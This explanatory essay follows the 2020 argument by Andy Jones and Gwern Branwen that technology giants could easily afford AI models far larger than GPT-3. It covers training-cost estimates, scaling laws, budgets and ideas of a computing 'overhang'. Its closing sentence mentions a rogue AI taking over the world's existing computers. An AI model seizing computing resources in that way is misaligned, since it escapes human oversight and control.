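# The 2020 argument that technology giants were underspending on AI scaling

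## GPT-3 and what it cost to train

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced it in May 2020, when it was the largest model of its kind. Outsiders estimated that the computing used to train it cost about $5 million. In the following months, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argued that this sum was trivial compared with the budgets of Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and that much larger models could therefore be built immediately if anyone chose to pay for them.

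Discussions of the argument often merge three questions: whether the firms had the money, whether they could have used it to train a much better model in 2020, and whether and when they spent it. All three start from an outsider's estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, which depends heavily on a few assumptions.

### The model and its first readers

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Brown, Mann and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but made the network bigger and trained it for longer on more text. The next largest "dense" model, the ordinary kind in which every parameter is used to process every word, was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion.

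People could use GPT-3 in a new way. In 2020, they usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and adjusting the model's parameters on them. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text the model had to continue, a method they called few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with them, which put it ahead of the best fine-tuned systems. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it reached 86.4%, where the previous record was 68.0%. But it scored little better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its longer texts tended to drift and contradict themselves.

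Early reactions to GPT-3 were divided. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, tweeted that hackers were fascinated and everyone else saw a toy. Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide* reprints the tweet. Branwen was fascinated. *The Scaling Hypothesis* presents it as striking that nobody had designed the model to learn from examples. The ability came with size and data, although the network was trained only to predict the next word. Branwen had also suspected that the gains from size would be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not.

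The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, read the same paper within days and called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had already shown how much size alone could do, and repeating the demonstration with a larger model added little. The blogger also doubted the few-shot results. The score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose when the model got one example instead of none but hardly moved with further examples, which seemed odd if the model was learning from them. OpenAI had supplied fifty solved sums for its arithmetic tests, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach the model that the forty-ninth had not. For practical work, nostalgebraist argued, spending a few days preparing a labelled dataset would get better results than few-shot prompting.

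One commenter replied that OpenAI had predicted, with GPT-2, that the same design would keep improving as it grew, and had now confirmed it. This reply matters more to the argument about money than the quarrel over few-shot learning does, because a rich firm can buy a larger copy of something that already works more easily than it can buy a new idea. The more mundane GPT-3 was, the easier it would be for such a firm to surpass it by spending more. Brown and colleagues also found that the improvement was regular. Over a further hundredfold increase in compute, GPT-3 stayed close to a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. But nostalgebraist argued that on many individual tests the gains seemed to be levelling off by 175 billion parameters, even while the overall prediction error fell smoothly, so a larger copy might be less useful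 than one would expect from the curve.

### Counting the operations

A training run is the long computation that produces a model's weights (its parameters) from data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second.

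For a model like GPT-3 anyone can do the count by hand. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token that passes through the network requires one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters by the more exact count, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

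6 × (174.6 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues exclude the "attention" step, which relates the words of a passage to each other, from this sum because it usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

Researchers often measure training compute in PFLOPS-days because raw FLOP counts this large are awkward to compare. One PFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PFLOPS-days, so a machine sustaining 10^15 operations per second would have needed about ten years. By the same method, T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter model of 2019, took about 380 PFLOPS-days, and GPT-2 took a few tens.

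### From operations to dollars

OpenAI published the operation count without a price. An outsider can still estimate one by working out how many hours of rented chip time the operations would fill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the calculation in its general form:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

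Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 1 because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Chuan Li published the best-known estimate of GPT-3's training cost in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* on 3 June 2020, within days of the GPT-3 paper. Li was chief science officer of Lambda Labs, a company that rents out GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI training runs. The GPT-3 paper had named the chip, Nvidia's V100. Li assumed a speed of 28 TFLOPS (28 trillion operations per second) and calculated that training would take 355 years on a single chip, or about 3.1 million chip-hours. At Lambda's own rate of $1.50 an hour, that comes to $4.6 million.

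The assumed speed is the weak point of Li's estimate. A V100's tensor cores, circuits designed for neural-network arithmetic, have a nominal speed of 112 TFLOPS. Li did not count on them, reasoning that real programs ran two to four times faster than the chip's basic 14 TFLOPS, not eight times faster as the specification sheet listed. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of machine learning, assumed 130 TFLOPS per chip. At that speed, the same operations take 27,956 chip-days, or just under 77 chip-years, and would cost about $1 million at Li's hourly price.

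A later energy figure strongly supports Li's estimate of 3.1 million chip-hours over the shorter time in *Carbontracker*. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), for which OpenAI supplied its own measurements of chip performance and power, puts the electricity for the run at 1,287 megawatt-hours. That is about 410 watts per chip over Li's chip-hours, which is believable for a processor rated at around 300 watts plus its share of the servers and cooling. The shorter time would imply about 1,900 watts per chip, far more than a V100 can draw. Li's 28 TFLOPS was a theoretical peak for a mode of operation that OpenAI probably did not use, but it seems to have been close to the speed the chips sustained.

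The hourly price is uncertain in both directions. TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* put an Amazon server with eight V100s at $10 to $30 an hour, depending on the contract. At $30, Li's chip-hours would cost nearly $12 million, though a customer of this size is unlikely to have paid that rate. The cost could also have been lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared cloud rental prices with hardware depreciation during training plus electricity, and found that the rental method gives costs about twice as high on average. OpenAI used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided on terms neither firm has made public, so "a few million dollars" is about as exact an estimate as the evidence allows.

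These figures cover only the final, successful training run. Li told TechTalks that the calculation was "extremely simplified" and that the real run would have cost more, since many chips working together lose time communicating. Before the final run there were also smaller trial models, failed attempts and a lot of tuning. TechTalks cites one expert's guess that such research costs 1.5 to 5 times as much as the final run, which would bring the total to between $11.5 million and $27.6 million. Cottier and colleagues, using records from the development of GPT-3 and similar models, give a lower estimate, in which all the computing for a project amounts to 1.2 to 4 times the final run.

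Neither range includes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3 and three later models. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, by Jones, allowed a larger share for labour, at $10 million on top of $5 million for computing, or two-thirds of the total. Combining Li's price with the top of the expert's range and the top of the staff range puts the whole project at about $54 million. That is more than ten times the famous figure, but still small for a large technology company. The distinction between the cost of the final training run and the cost of the whole project has since become more important. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024.

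Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and, at Amazon, warehouses. Research and development spending is largely pay for engineers and scientists, plus the equipment and computing they use up. How a training run appears in a firm's accounts depends on whether the firm rents or buys its chips. A firm that rents them records a running cost, while a firm that buys them records a capital outlay much larger than the cost of any one run. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues put the cost of buying the hardware at $800 million, and the cost of the final run, counting electricity and the part of the hardware's value it used up, at $40 million. Setting a $5 million run against a capex budget of billions therefore compares the cost of using some machines for a few months with the cost of buying them.

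### The trend before GPT-3

By 2020, people who followed AI scaling already knew the trend described in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The analysis covered the largest training runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to systems such as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Over that period, the compute used in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, which doubles every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

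OpenAI counted training operations directly when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the days of training, and assumed a utilisation of about a third. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 PFLOPS-days. They would not always agree so closely. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size is small compared with 300,000-fold growth.

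Faster chips explained some of the growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI concluded that the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

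GPT-3 was small relative to this trend. Branwen added it to OpenAI's graph and found that its 3,640 PFLOPS-days were only about twice the 1,860 that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had published 31 months earlier, in October 2017. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled about nine times in that period, growing by a factor of more than 500. A run on the trend line in May 2020 would have used roughly a million PFLOPS-days and cost about $1.3 billion, at the roughly $1,260 per PFLOPS-day implied by Li's estimate. A later check, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the old rate implied around ten doublings.

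Yet the cost was high enough to constrain OpenAI, even though Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. A bug in OpenAI's filtering software had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining the model on corrected data was infeasible because of the cost. If GPT-3 was the largest language model anyone had trained, and far richer firms were working on the same technology, why had nobody spent more than a few million dollars on a training run?

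## The argument as Andy Jones and Gwern Branwen made it

Jones thought nobody had spent more because the people who controlled the money had not realised what it could buy. *Are we in an AI overhang?* appeared on 27 July 2020 on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss the risks of AI. GreaterWrong (2020), which mirrors the forum, lists 106 comments under the post, including several of the best objections to it. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build transformative AI but had not, because no one knew it was possible. Once someone noticed, the resulting system would be far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared that this was the situation in mid-2020, and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms, "with timelines measured in months".

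### From $5 million to $1 billion

Jones's first premise was that GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious commercial value. If so, a firm could treat a larger model as an investment and weigh its cost as it would that of a factory or a new drug. Jones did not estimate the revenue, however. When a commenter asked where to read about the applications, others pointed to a collection of users' experiments and to the examples on OpenAI's website. One of those who replied thought the experiments were mostly fun and that only a few of OpenAI's examples had much commercial promise.

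Jones guessed that labour added $10 million to the usual $5 million for computing, based on the length of the GPT-3 paper's author list and the size of OpenAI. Jones seems to have meant the labour figure as a ceiling, since the opening of *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which the technology site Slashdot reprinted the next day, qualifies it with the words "on the outside".

Jones wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. That makes $120 billion a year for the three, which Jones rounded to $100 billion. With budgets that large, Jones argued, a firm could plausibly spend "$1bn or more" straight away on a model 100 times the size of GPT-3.

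A $1 billion project is about 1% of the combined budget, but the three firms would not have shared one. For a single firm, it is 2.5% of $40 billion, or 5% of the research budget alone. A chief executive would have to approve spending on that scale, though large firms do approve it. The spending gap, meaning the ratio between what a firm could pay for a training run and what the largest run had cost, is about 200 on these figures. Jones did not explain how the $1 billion would be divided, but a run costing a hundred times $5 million would take $500 million, leaving another $500 million for staff, trial runs and failures.

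As a precedent, Jones pointed to Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent. Waymo was raising money in rounds of $2 billion for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market than GPT-3. The example shows that investors would put billions into unproven AI, but it is an imperfect precedent for a training run. A funding round also pays for vehicles, engineers and years of testing, and investors can stop later spending if the early results are bad, whereas most of the money for a training run goes into one computation.

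Jones thought that only the executives' attitude kept the companies from spending more, and that they had to stop treating language models as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start counting the quarters until the models made a profit. One Slashdot reader criticized Jones for so easily calling such sums insignificant, saying that people love to say this about other people's money.

### The price of a PFLOPS-day

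Jones also argued that $5 million overstated what the computing needed to cost. The post gives two prices for a PFLOPS-day, both of which come from buying chips and charging the whole purchase to one year of work:

price per PFLOPS-day = (1,000 ÷ chip speed in TFLOPS) × price per chip ÷ 365

OpenAI's V100 chips cost about $10,000 each, and Jones assumed a speed of 30 TFLOPS. A machine that sustains one PFLOPS then needs 33 chips, which cost $333,000, or $913 a day over one year. Jones rounded this to $1,000. Each chip costs $1.14 an hour over the year, not far below Li's rental price of $1.50. Jones left out the servers, cabling and electricity, but also assumed that a chip was worthless after a year, when it would have years of use left.

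The second, much lower price is based on Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a video-game graphics card that sold for about $1,000. Jones credited it with 125 TFLOPS using its tensor cores. Eight of these cards provide a PFLOPS for $8,000, or $22 a day spread over a year, which Jones rounded up to $25. Jones blamed Nvidia's "monopolistic cloud contracts" for making data-centre computing ten times as expensive as it had to be, and attributed the rest of the difference to the tensor cores.

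Jones offered $25 per PFLOPS-day as a lower bound and did not expect anyone to train a model at that price. If that were possible, Jones conceded, someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner. The bound is very loose. The electricity OpenAI used suggests that its V100s sustained only about a quarter of their nominal tensor-core speed. If the gaming cards also reached a quarter of theirs, a PFLOPS-day would cost about $88. Even this assumes that thousands of consumer cards could exchange data as quickly as chips built for data centres.

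The table shows what one, 100 and 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute would cost at each of these prices. The first row uses the price implied by the $5 million estimate.

| Price per PFLOPS-day | GPT-3 (3,640 PFLOPS-days) | 100 GPT-3s | 1,000 GPT-3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,370 (from the $5 million estimate) | $5 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| $1,000 (V100 at 30 TFLOPS) | $3.6 million | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
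| $88 (gaming card at a quarter of nominal speed) | $320,000 | $32 million | $320 million |
| $25 (gaming card at full nominal speed) | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |

A hundredfold run fits within Jones's $1 billion at every price, but a thousandfold run does not. Jones's post understates the larger run, describing a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 as "1 ZFLOPS-day per model, $1bn per model". A ZFLOPS-day is a million PFLOPS-days, which would cost $1 billion at $1,000 each, but that is only enough compute for about 275 GPT-3s. Training 1,000 would take 3.64 million PFLOPS-days, or about 3.6 ZFLOPS-days, and cost $3.6 billion. Elsewhere, Jones writes of networking 500,000 V100s, the number a thousandfold run would need if GPT-3 took 500 chips for a year. At $10,000 apiece, those chips would cost $5 billion.

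The slip doesn't affect the case for a hundredfold run, but it weakens Jones's statement that existing technology budgets could support a scale-up of "100x-1000x" in the very near term, because $3.6 billion is 9% of one firm's $40 billion. Few firms would spend that much on one experiment with an uncertain result, unless they could get computing at closer to the gaming-card price.

### What else could have stood in the way

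Jones considered money first because rising investment had driven most of the recent growth in training compute. He then listed seven other things that might have prevented a much larger training run.

| Possible constraint | The difficulty | Jones's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | OpenAI's researchers expected the trend to break down at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days | Unresolved; perhaps a result of testing on short passages, more likely a misunderstanding on Jones's part |
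| Sequence length | GPT-3 handles 2,048 tokens at a time, and the cost of the simplest design rises with the square of the length | Many plausible fixes, though perhaps not within months |
| Data | A run 1,000 times larger would want 10 trillion tokens | Unlikely to matter |
| Bandwidth and latency | Connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500 | Possibly serious; better algorithms could help, but proving them might take longer than months |
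| Chip supply | Several hundredfold projects could use up Nvidia's output | Production could grow, but hardly within months |
| Commoditisation | If many firms train similar models, competition drives the profit towards zero | Doubtful while so much human work remained to replace; more important later |
| Running costs | Text from a model 1,000 times larger might cost $2 a page | Doubtful; still cheap compared with a human writer |

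The first of these could have defeated the whole argument. A limit of 10,000 PFLOPS-days is less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3, so at Jones's main price a firm could have reached it for $10 million. Further spending would have brought much less improvement. Jones noticed that this limit was "a long way short of the amount of cash on the table" and could not explain it away. OpenAI's researchers had run their tests on passages of 1,024 tokens, and Jones wondered whether longer passages would move the limit. In the comments, someone pointed out that GPT-3 was already close to it. Another commenter replied that the prediction was vague, since the break could come anywhere between 10,000 and a million PFLOPS-days, and that GPT-3 was still exactly on the old curve. That reply only partly helps Jones, because even a million PFLOPS-days, or 275 times GPT-3's compute, falls within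 the thousandfold increase that Jones had in mind.

Chip supply was the clearest obstacle to the timetable. Jones estimated that OpenAI had used about $5 million worth of V100s for a year, about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would therefore have needed a full quarter's sales, and three firms starting at once would have needed all of Nvidia's data-centre sales for nine months. Jones assumed that the training run would last a year, so a firm that wanted its model in three months would have needed four times as many chips. Google was better placed than the others because it designed its own AI processors, called TPUs.

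The estimates Jones gave for training data are consistent with one another. Jones assumed that the amount of text a model needs grows with the square root of its training compute, so a 1,000-fold increase in compute would require about 32 times GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, or just under 10 trillion. Jones thought the world's 130 million books would exceed that by themselves, which requires an average of about 77,000 words a book. The post did not address whether a firm could get legal, digital copies of them. Jones said only that collecting enough text should not be difficult once someone had decided it was useful.

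The same square-root rule makes running costs less of a problem than Jones supposed. Jones took the GPT-3 paper's figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages, guessed that hardware cost five times as much as electricity, and arrived at 500 pages per dollar. Multiplying the cost per page by 1,000 gave $2. But a model's running cost depends on its number of parameters. If part of a thousandfold increase in training compute goes to training on 32 times more text, the model grows only about 32 times, and a page costs about six cents.

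Jones admitted that solving the problems of sequence length, bandwidth and chip supply might take longer than months. He stated his forecast more confidently than his reasons for it. Most of these admissions would have done little to weaken the forecast if he had written "years" instead of "months".

The post ends with what Jones called "theorycrafting" about what might follow a thousandfold increase. If the resulting model was plainly better than people at a wide range of work, investors would supply more money until the largest models cost a substantial share of world output. Spending could then grow by another factor of 1,000, up to about $1 trillion per model. Jones doubted that markets could raise such a sum but noted that the Apollo programme had taken a comparable share of American GDP. If the model could not obviously compete with human workers, Jones expected progress to fall back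 to the pace of the 2010s.

### Branwen's comparisons

Branwen had made much the same case about two months earlier, but proposed spending less. The argument first appeared in the GPT-3 section of a monthly newsletter, Gwern's *May 2020 News* (2020), and Branwen later moved it to its own page, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The title refers to the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent mainly by being made larger and trained on more data. GPT-3 had kept improving along the predicted curve, so Branwen thought scaling to trillions of parameters was possible and useful. Branwen estimated that this would take "merely thousands of GPUs" and perhaps $10 million to $100 million, even without cheaper training methods.

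These budgets are plausible only if the amount of training text doesn't have to grow with the model. At $5 million per GPT-3, $100 million buys 20 times its training compute. If the text stays at 300 billion tokens, all of that increase can go into size, giving a model with about 3.5 trillion parameters. If the text has to grow along with the model, as in Jones's square-root rule, the same money buys fewer than 800 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model costs about $160 million. The difference hardly matters to a company with $40 billion to spend, but it leaves Branwen's budget somewhat short of what a model with trillions of parameters would cost.

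Branwen was arguing mainly with other researchers, many of whom thought GPT-3 had already cost too much. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled "much scoffing" at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains on tests. To make the price look small, Branwen compared it with that of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. GPT-3 had cost a little over 0.01% as much, and a model 100 times larger would cost up to 1%.

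The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1946 dollars, or roughly $23 billion in 2020 dollars by the inflation rates used in the essay. GPT-3's $5 million is about 0.02% of that. A run costing a hundred times as much, $500 million, would be about 2.2%, which is twice Branwen's figure but still a small share.

Branwen also compared GPT-3's cost with that of physics projects. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, had cost more than 5,000 times as much, in Branwen's words "to mostly fail". The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had cost more than $9 billion in 2010 dollars, and physicists were asking for $24 billion for a successor. The United States abandoned another collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it. Branwen also mentioned Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in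 1997. Its final version reputedly cost more than $5 million in dollars of the time, about the same as GPT-3.

The comparisons are an effective answer to researchers who thought $5 million was an outrageous price for an experiment, but they are less relevant to what a company ought to buy. Governments pay for colliders out of taxes, over decades, and do not expect the money back. Deep Blue is a better parallel because a company paid for it, but IBM got publicity for its $5 million and did not go on to build ever larger chess machines. Branwen's references to Waymo and DeepMind's AlphaGo are more relevant still to what Google might do, since Google's parent company had paid for both.

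Branwen also worked out a sum that no company could have paid. The scaling law for GPT-3, with the training compute C in PFLOPS-days, is

prediction error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

For GPT-3 this gives 1.73. Branwen estimated, from scattered test results, that people make about half as many errors as GPT-3 in predicting text, which would put the human level at about 0.86. The exponent is so small that halving the error would, by Branwen's estimate, take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute and cost some $10 trillion. OpenAI researchers had recently estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was halving every 16 months. If that continued, the price would fall to $1 billion by 2038.

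Branwen called this extrapolation irresponsible, and a model might become very useful long before it predicted text as well as a person does. The calculation still shows how much the word "trivial" depends on the goal. A single firm could afford a hundred GPT-3s in 2020, but matching people at prediction only by scaling up GPT-3 would have cost more than a firm could afford.

### Whether anyone would pay

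Jones and Branwen agreed that the large firms could afford a much bigger model, but disagreed about whether they would pay for one. Jones expected GPT-3 to change the executives' minds. He treated their indifference as a misunderstanding that one good demonstration could clear up, so he forecast a timeline of "months". A commenter on his post agreed, writing that executives would hardly need prompting to ask why a competitor had a capability they lacked.

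Branwen thought the indifference was more entrenched. In the essay's summary, Branwen called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". When a commenter on Jones's post asked what had stopped Google and DeepMind from training such models in secret, Branwen replied that they had no such models, because neither laboratory believed in the scaling hypothesis as OpenAI's leaders did. Branwen wrote that rivals could copy OpenAI's work fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions", which no amount of money or GPUs would supply, and that they would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late.

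Another commenter compared the firms with established carmakers, which had been slow to build electric cars even though it had been easy for fifteen years to think that electric cars were the future. The reply was that nobody had seriously doubted this, but that the future had always seemed far enough away that a small research programme would do.

Branwen did expect models to keep growing, and joked that a tenfold increase was not "cool" but 100 to 1,000 times would be. He and Jones disagreed less about what was coming than about when it would come and who would pay for it. Their views also call for different evidence. If Jones was right, several large firms should have announced enormous projects by 2021. Branwen proposed watching whether organisations beyond the few already training large models would join in or keep dismissing scaling.

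Branwen kept adding to the essay, so not all of it is a forecast from the spring of 2020. The sentence about an arms race mentions the public trial of GPT-3, which OpenAI opened only that summer. The passage on the courage of their convictions also appears in the reply to Jones, so at least one version of it dates from late July or after. Writing "a quarter year on" from GPT-3, Branwen remarked that no one had yet matched even the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, and repeated the observation on 26 October. By then Branwen could see that the response was slow. The essay had also asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people calmly discussed models 100 times larger, trained on 100 times more data of every kind. Branwen answered "Roughly, yes" in a note from October 2025, the latest relevant change to the essay.

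Jones had second thoughts much sooner, and nine months after the post called it "shrill".

### Whether Google was right to wait

Jones and Branwen both assumed that the firms were making a mistake. One commenter asked whether there might be a better than 30% chance that Google was not wrong, at least for the next five years or so. The commenter suggested that running the AI methods of 1997 on vastly more hardware would have improved their results without necessarily making them useful, and that the same might be true of the methods of 2020. Even a valuable product might not repay its cost. The commenter imagined a self-driving car that took $20 billion of computing to train. Competitors would eventually catch up, and the firm would have to earn the money back before they did.

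The reply accepted the 30% and thought it made no difference. Anyone who believed it would still be "pants-on-head loony" not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining 70% chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. In figures, the expected gain is

0.7 × $1 trillion − $1 billion = $699 billion

The prize is so large that the 70% hardly matters, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is enough for the bet to break even. If the run cost $20 billion, as in the commenter's example, the chance would need to be one in fifty.

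But even if there was a 70% chance that Google was wrong about scaling, its chance of winning a trillion dollars by spending one billion was lower. A model of the size that $1 billion could buy would have to be good enough to sell, and Google would have to build it first and keep a good part of the value. If the chance of a good enough model is 10%, the chance of being first is 25%, and the winner keeps 5% of the trillion dollars, the expected return on $1 billion is $1.25 billion. Although more optimistic numbers would restore most of the enormous gain, none of these illustrative ones is absurd, and together they make the bet an ordinary one.

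Jones saw no equivalent of a drug company's patent to protect a trained model, so competitors could sell something similar as soon as they had trained it. This commoditisation could limit how much the winner kept. Another commenter doubted that Google had much use for GPT-3, because it would cost far more to run than whatever completed sentences in Gmail, and the extra accuracy might add little. The commenter added that whoever at Google approved the $15 million would have to believe in a large market. Others answered that better representations of text could be worth billions to Google's search and advertising business, although Google was already using BERT, a smaller language model of its own, in search.

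The reply also compared spending now with never spending, but Google had the further option of waiting. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, a firm that waited that long would get the same model for half the price and could learn from other people's mistakes. A rival might move first, but if the other large firms had no intention of trying, as Branwen's pessimism suggested, Google could delay at little risk, except that OpenAI might find the money elsewhere.

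Waiting is harder to defend for a smaller experiment. A model with ten times GPT-3's training compute would have cost about $50 million at the prevailing estimate, or roughly 0.125% of one firm's annual budget in Jones's figures. Before anyone had to commit a billion dollars, it would have tested whether the scaling law held beyond 10,000 PFLOPS-days, the largest technical doubt in Jones's post.

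## Why unspent money was counted as an overhang

Jones thought that underinvestment in language models was dangerous as well as a missed opportunity, because a firm could make up for it all at once. If a larger GPT-3 needed no new idea, a firm only had to decide to train a model with 100 times the compute, and its board could make that decision in an afternoon. AI might then improve in one step by as much as it would otherwise have improved over several years, and nobody would have studied the models in between.

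Branwen argued much the same in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describing the limiting factor as "less hardware than human". Branwen asks whether any organisation will treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending on space. Branwen also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Wiener wrote that scientists who know a problem has an answer are about halfway to finding it. OpenAI had likewise shown what was possible by publishing its results, so a rival that changed its mind could catch up quickly.

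### Supercomputers that nobody gave to AI

The worry about idle computing power is older than language models. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match a person. He scaled this number up from the retina. Robot-vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's work, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade.

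But Moravec did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He asked why an owner would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available and physicists needed the machine for simulations. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

This comparison is between the price of one computer and the price of one worker, but a trained program can be copied. Elsewhere in the paper, Moravec predicted that factories would train programs on big computers, perhaps supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and copy the results into large numbers of robots. A $20 million machine used this way would supply the skills of a whole fleet. Jones's case for spending $1 billion on a language model also relies on the fact that a trained program can be copied.

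The economist Robin Hanson asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) why, if faster computers drove progress in AI, the field shouldn't fire most of its researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would have multiplied their computing power by 100. At the rate computers were improving, that equaled about seven years of progress in hardware. He added that the political fallout would probably have cut the field's funding by 90%.

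Moravec also explained why AI researchers had gone without supercomputers. A minor reason was that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and others did not believe they needed them. The major reason was money, since all the millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. Moravec suggested that "Microsoft or someone else" might one day decide to give its researchers far more computing power. Jones and Branwen thought that by 2020 the technology giants had the money to do this but did not believe it was needed.

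Later writers usually had a different shortage in mind, a lack of software for general intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considered what would happen if computers kept getting cheaper while nobody knew how to write that software. Whoever finally wrote it could run many fast copies at once on existing machines. The surplus of computing power could become very large. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom pointed out that if processor speed doubled every twelve months, it would rise a thousandfold in ten years.

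In the 2020 version, the software already existed, but nobody was willing to pay to run it at a larger scale. This kind of overhang is easier to measure than the distance to an undiscovered algorithm, because anyone can compare a firm's published budget with the estimated cost of GPT-3. It might also give more warning, because a firm that wants hundreds of thousands of chips has to order them and find buildings to put them in.

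### Budget and price

The difference between the two versions is clearer in a formula:

training compute = budget ÷ price per operation

A firm's training compute therefore grows by the increase in its budget multiplied by the fall in the price per operation. If the firm spends ten times as much and each operation costs half as much, its training compute rises twentyfold. Bostrom's kind of overhang builds up as prices fall, which takes years of work by chip designers and manufacturers, while Jones's depends on the budget, which can rise a hundredfold in a year if the firm approves it.

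The table shows what happens when firms close a hundredfold spending gap at different speeds. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the price per operation halves every two years.

| Time taken to close the gap | Yearly growth in compute from spending alone | Yearly growth with falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100-fold | 141-fold |
| 2 years | 10-fold | 14-fold |
| 5 years | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
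| 10 years | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year, enough to close the gap in five years, would be a large jump from the much slower growth of 2018 to 2021. It would still be slow compared with OpenAI's trend for 2012 to 2018, which works out at about 11.5-fold a year.

Another way to judge the size of a jump is by how long a firm would otherwise have to wait for it. If the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, a firm with a fixed budget would have to wait almost nine years to get what a budget 100 times larger could buy immediately.

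### Other kinds of unused capacity

By 2021 Branwen thought that GPT-3 had used up one overhang, the amount an industrial computer-science laboratory could spend on a project without a special budget. A much larger model would cost much more, though still only about a tenth of what a company might lose on a failed drug. Branwen warned against confusing this gap with several others.

One source of overhang is the falling price of hardware, which Branwen put at a halving every year or two. Another is compression, in which engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a large one. Branwen thought the student could often be about a hundredth of the size, so once the large model has been paid for, its abilities can spread to much cheaper machines. Branwen also mentioned the world's existing computers, which a rogue AI might take over.

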